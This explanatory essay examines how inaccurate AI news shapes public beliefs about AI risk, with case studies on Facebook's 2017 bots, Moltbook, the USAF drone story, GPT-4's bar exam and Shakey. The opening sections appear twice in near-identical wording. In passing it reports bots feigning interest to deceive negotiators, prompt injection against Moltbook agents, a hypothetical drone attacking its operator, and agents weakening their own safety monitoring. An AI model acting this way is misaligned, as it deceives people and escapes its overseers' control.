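# How inaccurate media stories about AI's history affect what the public believes about AI risk

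## What a media narrative is and how it could change a belief about AI risk

A media narrative is a storyline that recurs across many news items and from which readers learn what artificial intelligence (AI) is, what it has done and where it is heading. Two examples are that machines will soon outthink their makers and that chatbots only repeat their training text. Some narratives date back to the earliest computers. In 1946 American newspapers introduced ENIAC, the Army's new calculating machine, as an "electronic brain", and Martin (1995), in *ENIAC*, blamed such headlines for decades of awe and disappointment about computers.

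Critics of today's coverage make a similar complaint. An essay in The Conversation (2026) attributes hype, fear and weaker regulation to misleading metaphors. Morris (2026), in *VET*, argues that exaggerated positions in news and social media hinder public understanding, whether they make AI look more dangerous, more wonderful or more useless than it is. In short, the complaint is that bad reporting has misled the public about AI, and many people accept it without much thought.

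The claim that inaccurate coverage has given people false beliefs about AI risk has three parts: the coverage was wrong, people hold false beliefs, and the coverage caused those beliefs. Each part needs its own evidence. Showing that a story was wrong requires comparing it with the paper, transcript or announcement behind it. Showing that people believe something false requires asking them and knowing the right answer. This is easy for a plain fact, such as whether a company switched off a certain program. It is much harder for a risk judgment, a person's view of how likely and how serious harm from AI is, because specialists disagree so widely. Morris reports that Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, has put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 20% and even 50% in different interviews, while the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky puts it near 100%. Without an agreed figure, a survey can't count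 a member of the public who answers 15% as mistaken.

Showing that coverage causes false beliefs is harder still. Coverage and beliefs could both be wrong without being linked, for example if people got their ideas from films. Reporters may also share their readers' misconceptions and repeat them in their stories. *AI as We Describe It* (2025) treats the media as both reflecting and shaping public attitudes, and cites polls in which attitudes to new technology resemble those in the news. That resemblance could come from influence in either direction.

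### Factual errors and misleading frames

One way coverage can go wrong is by making a factual error, which is a statement that the primary source shows to be false or that becomes false because the writer left out a condition. Suppose a laboratory tests whether an AI program can talk people out of their passwords. The program exchanges messages with 400 volunteers, each holding a made-up password, and 100 give it up. A human actor tries the same with another 400 and gets 40. A reporter who writes that AI steals the passwords of one person in four has overstated the result, because the passwords weren't real and the volunteers knew they were in a study. It would be just as bad to write that AI is still no match for a human con artist, since the program got more passwords than the actor did.

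Another reporter could get every figure right, mention the made-up passwords, and still spend nine paragraphs out of ten on what the program will do for the company's sales. An editor would find no errors in the story. The trouble would be its framing. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, describes framing as selecting some aspects of reality and making them more noticeable, so that a text promotes a particular view of what the problem is, who caused it, how to judge it and what to do. Entman argues that journalists can follow all the rules of objective reporting and still leave most readers without a balanced picture, because a few opposing facts scattered through an article do not challenge its main frame.

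Some stories are hard to classify as either false or slanted. *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, a checklist for reporters, lists comparisons between AI tools and human skill as a pitfall because they can hide how narrow the settings are in which the tools work. A reporter may give a tool's score accurately but leave out the setting. Whether that omission makes the sentence false or only slanted depends on exactly what the reporter claimed.

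## What a media narrative is and how it could change a belief about AI risk

A media narrative is a storyline that recurs across many news items and from which readers learn what artificial intelligence (AI) is, what it has done and where it is heading. Examples include the stories that machines will soon become smarter than the people who made them and that chatbots only repeat their training text. Some narratives date back to early computers. In 1946, American newspapers introduced ENIAC, the Army's new calculating machine, as an "electronic brain". Martin (1995) argued in *ENIAC* that such headlines caused decades of awe and disappointment about computers.

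Critics of today's coverage make a similar complaint. An essay in The Conversation (2026) blames misleading metaphors for hype, fear and weaker regulation. Morris (2026), in *VET*, argues that exaggerated positions in news and social media hinder public understanding, whether they make AI look more dangerous, more wonderful or more useless than it is. In short, the complaint is that bad reporting has misled the public about AI, and many people accept this without much thought.

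The claim that inaccurate coverage has misled the public about AI combines three claims: the coverage was wrong, people hold wrong beliefs, and the coverage caused those beliefs. Each needs its own proof. Showing that a story was wrong requires comparing it with the paper, transcript or announcement behind it. Showing that people believe something false requires asking them what they believe and knowing the right answer. This is easy for a plain fact, such as whether a company switched off a certain program. It is much harder for a risk judgment, a person's view of how likely and how serious harm from AI is, because specialists disagree so widely. Morris reports that Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, has put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 20% and even 50%, while the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky puts it near 100%. Researchers therefore can't mark a member of the public wrong for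 answering 15%.

Showing that coverage caused a belief is harder still. Coverage and beliefs could both be wrong without being linked, for example if people got their ideas from films. Reporters may also share their readers' misconceptions and repeat them in their stories. *AI as We Describe It* (2025) treats the media as both reflecting and shaping public attitudes, and cites polls in which attitudes to new technology resemble the stance of news coverage. That resemblance is consistent with influence in either direction.

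### Factual errors and misleading frames

A factual error is a statement that the primary source shows to be false, or that becomes false because the writer left out a condition. Suppose a laboratory tests whether an AI program can talk people out of their passwords. The program exchanges messages with 400 volunteers, each holding a made-up password, and 100 of them reveal it. A human actor tries the same with another 400 and gets 40 passwords. A reporter who writes that AI steals the passwords of one person in four has overstated the result, because the passwords weren't real and everyone knew it was a study. It would be just as bad to understate the result by writing that AI is still no match for a human con artist.

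A reporter could get every figure right, mention the made-up passwords, and still spend nine paragraphs out of ten on what the program will do for the company's sales. The article would have no factual errors, but its frame, the choice of which aspects of a subject to stress, would be a problem. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, describes framing as selecting some aspects of reality and making them more noticeable, so that the text promotes a particular view of what the problem is, who caused it, how to judge it and what to do. He argues that journalists can follow all the rules of objective reporting and still leave most readers without a balanced picture, because a few opposing facts scattered through an article do not challenge its main frame.

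It can be hard to tell whether a story is false or merely slanted. *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism* lists comparisons between AI tools and human skill as a pitfall because they hide how narrow the settings are in which the tools work. Such a story may report a score accurately but leave out the setting, and whether that makes it false depends on exactly what the reporter claimed.

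### From the laboratory to a policy preference

News of a laboratory test passes through several people before it reaches a voter and affects their opinion on regulation, and details can be lost at each step. The researchers know the conditions of the test, but those conditions often start to disappear in the press release. Health research has good measurements of this. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the journal articles behind them and with 668 related news stories.

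| Exaggeration beyond the journal article | Press releases that contained it | News stories that contained it when the release did | News stories that contained it when the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Stronger claim that one thing causes another | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animal or cell results applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Much of the exaggeration therefore existed before any journalist saw the research, though newsrooms added some. The study is observational, and some findings may tempt both press officers and reporters to exaggerate, so the figures do not prove that the releases caused the errors. Exaggeration also did not clearly increase coverage. News outlets covered 59% of releases with inflated advice and 52% of the rest, a difference that chance could explain.

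An AI company's announcement may have no journal article to support it, which leaves a reporter with less to check. Critics in Straight Arrow News' *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening* complain that company announcements, platform algorithms and newsroom speed heavily shape AI news. Their complaint fits a finding in *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026), which studied 208 articles published in three leading US newspapers between July 2021 and June 2022. The tone was more positive when developers or vendors were the only people discussing their own tools.

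Headlines leave out even more, and Martin cites the sociologist Dorothy Nelkin's point that people who only scan them may come away with a different picture from careful readers, because the qualifications are deep in the text. In 2023 many scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to Morris, some of them may have meant only that the risk was above zero, perhaps over a very long time, but headlines implied that credible authorities thought extinction might be near. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who blames the market because shallow or sensational technology stories cost less to produce and often attract more readers.

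A story's effect on belief also depends on the reader. A reader may take the 2017 reports of Facebook chatbots with a private language as a joke, or may believe them and still conclude nothing about AI in general. Two people with the same risk judgment can also want different policies. One may want a ban, and the other a bigger national programme to stay ahead of rivals. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a study in which people who read about AI as technological progress became more supportive of related policies, while people who read about its risks became less so. To tell which group favours regulation, we would need to know whether those policies promote AI or restrain it.

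### Four accounts of media influence

Agenda-setting is the idea that news coverage influences which subjects people think are important much more than what they think about them. McCombs and Shaw's *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* quotes Bernard Cohen's line that the press is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". During the 1968 US presidential campaign, McCombs and Shaw asked 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not finally decided how to vote, to name the key issues. They also coded the political content of the newspapers, magazines and television news that served the town. The emphasis the media gave to issues correlated with the emphasis voters gave them at 0.967, where 1 is a perfect match. McCombs and Shaw conceded that this did not prove their case. Voters would have been thinking about the Vietnam War anyway, for example. If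 AI news works by agenda-setting, accuracy hardly matters, because a false story about a rogue program and a true one would both push AI risk up the list of worries.

Framing concerns which aspects of a subject people consider once they are paying attention to it. Describing AI mainly as a race between countries makes developing it faster seem the natural response, while describing it as a dangerous product suggests testing it before sale. Entman treats what a frame omits as just as important as what it includes, since readers can hardly consider an interpretation they have never met. He also warns that a frame found in a text may not influence its audience, who bring their own ideas to it.

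Cultivation is a slower process, which George Gerbner and colleagues describe in Bryant and Zillmann's *Media Effects* (2002). They developed the theory for television, above all drama, and argue that years of exposure to the whole pattern of programmes gradually pull viewers' picture of the world towards the one on screen. To measure this, they compare light, medium and heavy viewers of similar background and see how many more of the heavy viewers give the "television answer" to questions about real life. Applied to AI, the theory implies that decades of films and headlines would matter far more than any single false story. But heavy viewers may differ from light ones in ways the comparison misses. Gerbner and colleagues consider it misleading to ask whether the viewing or the outlook came first, because people are born into a world that already has television, but the question still matters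 for deciding whether coverage caused a belief.

In *What We Know About the Effects of Mass Communication*, Klapper (1957) argued that the media are far more likely to reinforce what people already think than to change it, a view known as the limited-effects account. People choose what to read, interpret it to suit their views, remember the parts that fit those views, and discuss it with friends who mostly agree with them. In a study of voters during the 1940 US presidential campaign, keeping or strengthening an existing view was about ten times as common as converting to the other side. In a study of the 1948 campaign, the ratio was nine to one.

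How far this applies to AI is disputed. Klapper allowed that the media can have direct effects where the usual filters do not operate, and his evidence came from elections, in which most voters had long-standing loyalties. Nelkin, quoted by Martin, argued that on esoteric scientific subjects the press in effect defines reality for readers who have no knowledge of their own. Personal experience may filter news about AI's everyday failings much better than news about extinction, because many people now have plenty of experience with chatbots but nobody has experience of losing control of a superhuman machine.

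### Three rival expectations

Some critics expect hype and alarm to make people fear a machine that does not exist. The researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt calls this an "AI panic". According to Nieman Lab, she complains that stories about future extinction draw attention away from present problems such as discrimination and AI's use of energy and water. Morris expects what she calls Doom narratives to make readers overestimate the chance of very unlikely events and the abilities of current systems.

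Morris also describes the opposite danger. She argues that Denial, her name for the view that AI barely works, encourages people to ignore the technology. Normalcy, her name for the view that AI will spread slowly, as electricity did, leaves the public and policymakers complacent, she says, about how much time they have to prepare. Science fiction could have a similar effect. A still from a *Terminator* film above a serious article may persuade readers that the danger is fictional, though this conjecture needs testing. Ordinary business coverage might also make people complacent. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing" of AI.

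Others, whose views are closer to Klapper's, expect press errors to matter little compared with personal experience and politics. *Framing Effects* summarizes a survey experiment that Bechtel and colleagues ran during a heated Swiss referendum on immigration. Voters who saw different frames and party messages fell back on their existing party attachments, regardless of the frame. Some researchers also doubt that coverage of AI is as bad as critics suppose. Vicsek and colleagues found it cautious on the whole, and the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports that researchers who studied three newspapers warn against dismissing AI journalism as mere hype.

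The same silly story could frighten one reader and lead another to dismiss AI risk, so a study that measured only the average change in belief might find no effect.

### Random assignment and effect size

If a survey finds that people who follow AI news are more worried about AI, the news may have worried them, worried people may seek out the news, or some trait such as education may cause both. Researchers can test whether the news has an effect by running a survey experiment. They recruit a thousand people, randomly give each one either an alarming article about AI or an article about something else, and then ask everyone the same questions. Because the articles are assigned at random, the groups differ in age, politics and earlier worries only by luck, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference in their answers luck is likely to produce. A difference well beyond that comes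 from the article.

In a famous experiment that Entman retells, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked participants to choose between programmes for fighting an invented disease expected to kill 600 people. In one version, a programme would save 200 people for certain, and 72% chose it. In the other, the same programme was described as one under which 400 people would die, and only 22% chose it. The difference came from the wording. But the participants had no earlier opinion about the disease, and nobody was arguing the other side.

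Studies use different scales, so researchers convert their results into an effect size. The most common, written *d*, is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. If readers of the alarming article rate the danger of AI at 54 out of 100, the comparison group rates it at 50, and the standard deviation is 20, then *d* = (54 − 50) / 20 = 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. At 0.2, the two groups' answers overlap almost entirely. If answers follow a bell curve, about 58% of the article's readers score above the comparison group's average, compared with 50% if the article had no effect. Researchers need roughly 400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect that small.

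*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) pooled 138 experiments on political framing and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions. These effects were small in more realistic studies where people saw competing frames, and the effects on behaviour were negligible.

Experiments measure how a text affects people who read it, usually once and just before answering questions. They cannot reproduce a lifetime of films and headlines, so they are a poor test of cultivation. They also provide little information about how many people a text reaches. If an article shifts its readers' beliefs by 0.2 standard deviations and one adult in five reads it, the average national shift is 0.04. To detect that shift reliably, pollsters would need about 9,800 people in each of two polls, one before the article and one after.

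## Checking a news story about AI against its source

Researchers have to show that a story is wrong before they can measure its effect on readers. The first step is to find the story's primary source. News sites often cite one another, so this can mean following links back through several articles. For older stories, such as Life magazine's 1970 article on the robot Shakey, the source may be an interview that people remember differently.

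The next step is to split the story, including its headline, into separate claims. "Lab shuts down AI that taught itself to steal passwords" contains at least three: the program stole passwords, it worked out how to do so without help, and the lab shut it down for that reason. Some may be true and others false, so judging each claim is more useful than judging the article as a whole.

The reader can then ask four questions about each assertion. What did the system do? Who set it up, and what did they train or instruct it to do? Under what conditions did it act? Which decisions did people make, and which did they leave to the system? The answers tend to reveal one of five faults. The examples in the table all misreport the made-up password test from the previous section, in which the program fooled a quarter of its volunteers and the human actor fooled a tenth.

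| Fault | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invented event | It never happened | "AI empties volunteers' bank accounts" |
| Dropped condition | It happened, but only in circumstances that the story leaves out | "AI steals one password in four", with no mention that the passwords were made up |
| Wrong cause | It happened for a different reason | "Lab halts test as AI grows too persuasive", when the test ended because every volunteer had taken a turn |
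| Inflated comparison | The yardstick does not support the conclusion | "AI beats professional con artists", when it beat one actor |
| Misplaced credit | Somebody else did part of the work | "AI invents its own tricks", when the researchers wrote them |

All of these faults can make AI look weaker as well as stronger. "AI fails to fool three people in four" is accurate, but it leaves out that the actor failed to fool nine in ten. Finding out how common each fault is would require counting them across many stories. The cases below are included because people have investigated them well.

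### Facebook's negotiating chatbots

In 2017 Facebook's AI laboratory was trying to build bots that could bargain with people. In the set-up described in *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), two bots had to divide five to seven objects (books, hats and balls). Each bot had its own private list of what the objects were worth. If they agreed on a split, each scored the value of its share, up to 10 points. If their final answers conflicted, both scored nothing.

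The bots first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, which made them fluent but too willing to compromise. They then practised against another bot through reinforcement learning, a method that makes whatever earned a high score more likely next time. The score depended only on the deal, so training did not reward the bots for keeping to English. If one bot happened to repeat a word and its partner responded with a good offer, training could strengthen both habits, whether or not a person could follow them. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, compared the result to shorthand, in which writing "the" five times might be a request for five copies of an item. One bot wrote "balls have zero to me to me to me" and went on repeating "to me".

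The researchers wanted bots that could talk to people, so they stopped one of the two bots from learning, which left the other with a partner that still imitated human English. They also went back to training on the human conversations after every four rounds of reinforcement learning. Facebook's public post, *Deal or no deal?*, described both the drift and these changes in mid-June.

The panic came more than six weeks later. *How The Story Of Facebook "Shutting" Its AI* (Sneha, 2017), written for the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, traced how it spread. On 14 July the website Co.Design interviewed the researchers and accurately explained that Facebook had decided to make the bots use plain English. The next day Elon Musk told American governors that AI was a fundamental risk to civilisation, and he and Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, were soon arguing about it in public. On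 29 July the website Inquisitr took the odd bot dialogue from Co.Design's article and turned it into a story about Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. Tech Times linked to Inquisitr. The news agency IANS, which also got the order of events wrong, cited Tech Times, and most Indian outlets picked the story up from IANS.

The Logical Indian's *Did Facebook Shut Down A "Creepy AI" For Inventing Its Own Language?* quotes the headline "Facebook engineers panic, pull plug on AI after bots develop their own language". The part about the language is roughly true. Mike Lewis, the paper's first author, told the fact-checking site Snopes that the bots had, in some sense, a simple language that people found hard to understand. The rest of the headline is wrong, mainly about why anything was stopped. Lewis said that there was no panic and that the project continued. The team had stopped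 some experiments and adjusted the training because bots that people couldn't understand were useless for bargaining with people. Business Standard's *Media coverage of Facebook AI malfunction irresponsible* (2017) reports a Facebook post in which Batra complained that changing an experiment's parameters is not the same as "unplugging" an AI. Mark Wilson, who wrote the Co.Design article, admitted to BOOM that reprogramming the bots probably did involve shutting them down briefly.

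Some of the debunking was careless too. In *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?*, The Register blamed a "software bug" and wrote that the bots were hardly using a language, "let alone developing one". But Lewis describes a choice about what to reward, and Facebook wrote in its post that the bots developed their own language for negotiating. A reader who concluded that the bots had merely broken down would still be mistaken.

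Another finding in the paper deserved more attention than the shorthand. Some bots pretended to want an object that was worthless to them so they could later "give it up" for something valuable. Nobody had programmed them to do this, and Lewis and colleagues called it deception. None of the headlines that BOOM and The Register collected mention it. Facebook's own post did, but it described the bots' bargaining more favorably than the paper did, stating that the model negotiates until it achieves a successful outcome. In the paper, the most aggressive bot reached a deal with people only 57% of the time, compared with 76.5% for the bot that only imitated humans, because people preferred to walk away with nothing.

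### Moltbook

Moltbook is a forum, similar to Reddit, on which only AI agents were supposed to post. An agent is a chatbot that can also use software tools for its owner. The site opened on 28 January 2026, and within days agents appeared to be founding a religion, denouncing humanity and asking for private channels that people could not read. The New York Post wrote in a headline that "bots are plotting humanity's downfall", according to *No, AI Isn't Plotting Humanity's Downfall on Moltbook* (Brown, 2026).

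Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI, investigated the three most viral screenshots of AI agents discussing private communication. According to Live Science's *What is Moltbook?*, Stewart found that two led back to people marketing AI messaging apps and that the third showed a post that did not exist. The first two therefore can't be credited to the agents alone, though Stewart's evidence doesn't settle who typed the words. The Verge's *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots* more cautiously reported that people seemed to have written, or at least directed, some of the viral posts.

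Anyone could have written the posts on Moltbook. The security company Wiz looked at the site's code and within minutes found a key that opened its entire database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that about 17,000 people owned the site's 1.5 million registered agents, that the site had no way of telling an agent from a person with a script, and that outsiders could edit posts, which Wiz confirmed by editing one. This is a serious problem for any story that treats a Moltbook post as the words of a machine. Specialists as well as reporters believed the site's claims. The abstract of *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026), from researchers at Norway's Simula laboratory, describes 1.5 million accounts with "minimal human oversight".

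Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to estimate how much of the activity on Moltbook was human. Agents on the site normally wake on a schedule, every four hours or more, decide whether to post, and go dormant again. A person who tells an agent to post immediately breaks that rhythm. For each account, Li therefore divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average. A result below 0.5 meant regular timing, which Li treated as a sign of autonomy, and a result above 1 suggested human intervention. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5 and 54.8% scored above 1. Li also looked for the origins of six viral themes, such as the religion and the hostility to humans, and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent.

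An account's timing is an imperfect clue to whether a person is directing it. A faulty connection could make an autonomous agent irregular, and a marketer could schedule advertisements every four hours. Li found no link between an account's timing and promotional wording in its posts. A 44-hour shutdown provides better evidence that irregular timing reflects human involvement. Every agent needed its owner to log it in again afterward, and irregular accounts dominated the first hours back online, as one would expect if their owners were paying attention. But even a regular agent isn't independent of people. *When Agents Talk* (2026), a study of the platform, found that owners write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and it therefore compares the agents to programmable personas.

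Kahn (2026) interviewed Batra for *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, and Batra felt he was watching the same movie again. Kahn pointed out that the 2017 and Moltbook cases have different explanations. Facebook's bots drifted from English because they were learning from rewards. The models on Moltbook had finished their training and were not learning from their posts. They had been trained on a great deal of science fiction and many Reddit threads, both of which are likely to include requests for private chats. Fortune published Kahn's article on 3 February and, three days later, Huamani (2026), *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, under a headline in which agents "plot to overthrow humans".

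Moltbook was still dangerous, and Batra called the underlying software "a security nightmare". The open database exposed 1.5 million keys that would let a stranger take over agents' accounts, along with 35,000 email addresses and private messages, some of which contained passwords to other services. People also targeted the agents with prompt injection attacks, in which somebody plants instructions in a text in the hope that an AI system will read and follow them, for example by handing over its owner's data. The Simula researchers counted 506 such attacks among 19,802 posts and 2,812 comments from the first three days. Michael Riegler, one of the researchers, explained in Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale* that the manipulative agents were following people's instructions. An agent with access to its owner's files can do harm on a stranger's orders even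 if it has no wish to overthrow anybody.

### When the source itself is wrong

Comparing a story with its source can fail if the source is mistaken, as with the "AI drone that killed its operator." *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* (Robinson and Bridgewater, 2023) covered a conference at Britain's Royal Aeronautical Society where Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke. The passage, preserved in Willison (2023), describes a simulated test in which a drone's job was to destroy missile sites, with a human giving the final go-ahead. In this account, training had taught the drone to prefer destroying the sites, so it attacked the operator who kept refusing permission.

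A journalist who checked the viral story against the Society's report would have found that they matched. The Air Force then denied that any such simulation had taken place and called the story "a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation", according to Air Force Times' *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023). The Society added a correction in which Hamilton admitted to misspeaking. The event was invented, and a journalist could have discovered that only by asking whoever would have run the test. Even then, the evidence is a denial from an interested party, and Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* acknowledges that limit on what outsiders can verify. But Hamilton never withdrew the warning. Dunya News' *Simulation of AI drone killing its human operator was hypothetical* quotes the colonel calling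 the scenario "a plausible outcome".

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated version of the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass, with a score in the top 10% of test-takers. News outlets repeated this widely. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, looked for the basis of the ranking and found that the exam's administrators don't publish percentiles. The ranking was most likely based on a chart from the February exam in Illinois. Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, so the competition is weaker.

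| Comparison group | GPT-4's estimated percentile, whole exam | Essays only |
|---|---|---|
| July test-takers | 68th | 48th |
| First-time test-takers | 62nd | 42nd |
| People who passed | 48th | 15th |

GPT-4's score is about 298 out of 400 in every row, so the fault is an inflated comparison with other test-takers. Martínez reproduced OpenAI's result on the multiple-choice half but had doubts about how the essays were graded. GPT-4's lower rankings against first-time test-takers and people who passed depend on assumptions about how scores are distributed, and VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the original researchers reject Martínez's conclusion. Neither side's figures would justify a story that GPT-4 had failed, since its score was well above the July midpoint of about 282.

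In October 2025 an OpenAI executive gave GPT-5 credit for other people's mathematics. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of unsolved problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. Scientific American describes how another mathematician, Mehtaab Sawhney, asked ChatGPT about one of them and received a reference to a paper that had already solved it. Sawhney and Mark Sellke of OpenAI then used ChatGPT to find lost solutions to nine more, which was a useful way to recover forgotten papers. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Sellke correctly wrote that the ten problems had been "listed as open". Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, reworded this in his own post, saying that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved" problems. Bloom called that "a dramatic misrepresentation", since GPT-5 had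 found papers that he hadn't known about. Weil deleted the post.

Credit for a discovery can also remain in dispute. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 copies of its model Claude had discovered a new enzyme system in 21 hours of searching DNA databases. The system resembled CRISPR, the bacterial defence that scientists have adapted for editing genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a former doctoral researcher at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN (2026), in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, that a Copenhagen team had already made essentially the same finding and had shared the unpublished work with Claude. He didn't accuse anyone of deliberate copying, but he suspected that people had steered the search more than the announcement implied. Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that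 its biology team could not see them. Both accounts could be true. A full record of the instructions people gave Claude would help show how far the discovery was its own, and until outsiders can examine one, a careful headline would leave that question open.

Mistakes in a source can also make AI look worse than it is. In June 2025, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave increasingly large puzzles to "reasoning" models, which write out long working before they answer, and found that accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. Many commentators and news stories took this as proof that the models couldn't really reason. Two of the later criticisms concerned the test itself. In one puzzle, pairs of characters must cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, so the researchers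 had marked the models as failing at a puzzle with no solution. Another puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, requires moving a stack of *n* discs between pegs, which takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Fifteen discs need 32,767 moves, more than the models had room to write out in one answer.

Alex Lawsen made both points in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), and reported that models could write a short program to print the fifteen-disc solution. Lawsen later explained that the reply had begun as a joke and contained errors. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela et al., 2025), a more careful re-run, found that the models solved river crossings with over 100 pairs once the puzzles were solvable. They still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, which takes only 255 moves and fits easily in one answer. So the models did have a weakness, but the coverage greatly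 exaggerated it, mostly by blaming poor reasoning for failures that had other causes.

### How verdicts age

A fact-check of a story covers one claim about one system at one time. GPT-5 did not solve those ten Erdős problems in October 2025, but that did not mean AI could only look up other people's proofs. A few months later, the mathematician Terence Tao credited a newer model with a solution, as The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* reports. Tao also cautioned that the problems differ enormously in difficulty and that one open for 50 years may never have had anyone's serious attention, which is worth remembering when reading any such story. By 2026 the research group Epoch AI was using the problems to measure progress, and its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* counted 652 of the 1,217 on Bloom's site as unsolved.

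AI systems have since proved famous open problems in mathematics, and in October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened their own safety monitoring. Someone who had learned from the Erdős post and the Facebook bots to laugh at such headlines would have laughed at these too. A new story's resemblance to an old false one is no evidence that it is false, because a true story about agents evading oversight would have much the same headline.

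Some of the people who debunked these stories still take the risks seriously. Stewart, who exposed the Moltbook screenshots, told The Verge that AI scheming is real and could become more common. Kahn warned that future agents that keep learning from rewards while they work together might well develop private ways of communicating that people would struggle to monitor. If a newspaper reports that this has happened, readers can use the 2017 story to decide what to ask, starting with what the agents were rewarded for and what the researchers changed when they noticed, but the answers must come from the new experiment's records.

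## Checking claims about what AI researchers once promised

Some people dismiss today's warnings about AI because of what researchers said fifty or sixty years ago. They argue that experts have always promised a machine as intelligent as a person within a few years and have always been wrong. American Heritage (2001) contrasted confident sentences from two founders of the field, Marvin Minsky and Herbert Simon, with humbler remarks from later years. The *Marvin Minsky* entry on the website Boys Who Cried AI records a prediction from 1970 and the year in which it expired. Readers can check such quotations against their sources, just as they can check a story about a chatbot, and some are much better supported than others.

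### Life magazine's "first electronic person"

The prediction on that website comes from Darrach (1970), *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a Life magazine article about a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI). In the opening scene, a scientist types an order to push a block off a platform. The robot rolls down a corridor at about four miles an hour, stopping to look through each open door, and finds the platform in the fourth room. The platform is too high for its wheels, so it pushes a ramp into place, drives up and pushes the block off. Darrach then quotes Minsky, of MIT, as promising "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years, which would become a genius within months. Many other researchers Darrach asked found this timetable wishful, and a common reply was "Give us 15 years."

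Muehlhauser (2016), in research for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, collected the evidence against the article. Bert Raphael, one of the robot's builders, told the historian Pamela McCorduck that the team was changing computer systems throughout Darrach's visit and "never demonstrated anything for him", and that many of the quotations were imaginary or out of context. According to McCorduck, Minsky wrote a long rebuttal, and in a 1997 book Minsky called the prediction "made up". Raphael and Minsky had reputations to protect, and Muehlhauser did not find a copy of the rebuttal. But the article also contains mistakes that do not depend on anyone's memory. It misspells the robot's name, Shakey, as "Shaky" and calls Alan Turing, the British computing pioneer, "Ronald Turing". Darrach also wrote that the robot, with the right devices and basic instructions, could explore the moon for months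 without guidance from Earth, while the historian Daniel Crevier wrote that it "could barely negotiate straight corridors!"

Crevier's remark may understate what the robot could do. A caption dated October 1969 in the online robot history *1967* describes Shakey using a ramp to push a box off a platform, and the Computer History Museum's *Shakey* page describes the robot's environment as a set of rooms with blocks and ramps. According to the online history's summary of Raphael's book, the team finished a first version in late 1969 and had replaced almost everything except the robot's body by the end of 1971. That fits Raphael's account of a changeover during Darrach's visit. Darrach may therefore have based an eyewitness scene that never took place on something the robot could really do.

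Minsky's later account of what he believed in 1970 is also open to doubt. He recalled agreeing with John McCarthy, another founder of the field, that an intelligent machine might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. The earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing that range dates from 1981, and the earliest similar remark he found by McCarthy dates from 1977. McCarthy had made the point earlier, in a letter to the British researcher Donald Michie (Stanford University, 1972), where he said the goal might take five hundred years or only five. The letter does not show that Minsky agreed, and in 1967 Minsky had written that "within a generation" the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved". Darrach may still have invented the quotation, as Minsky said, even if Minsky was less cautious in 1970 than he remembered. An accurate account would say that Life quoted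 the prediction and Minsky denied making it, but the Boys Who Cried AI entry leaves out the denial.

### Herbert Simon on work

Simon's most quoted prediction, that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do", does come from his own writing, a 1960 essay on whether machines would manage corporations. But in the next sentence he explains which jobs people would keep, using comparative advantage, the idea that each worker should do the jobs at which they are *relatively* best, even if somebody else is better at everything.

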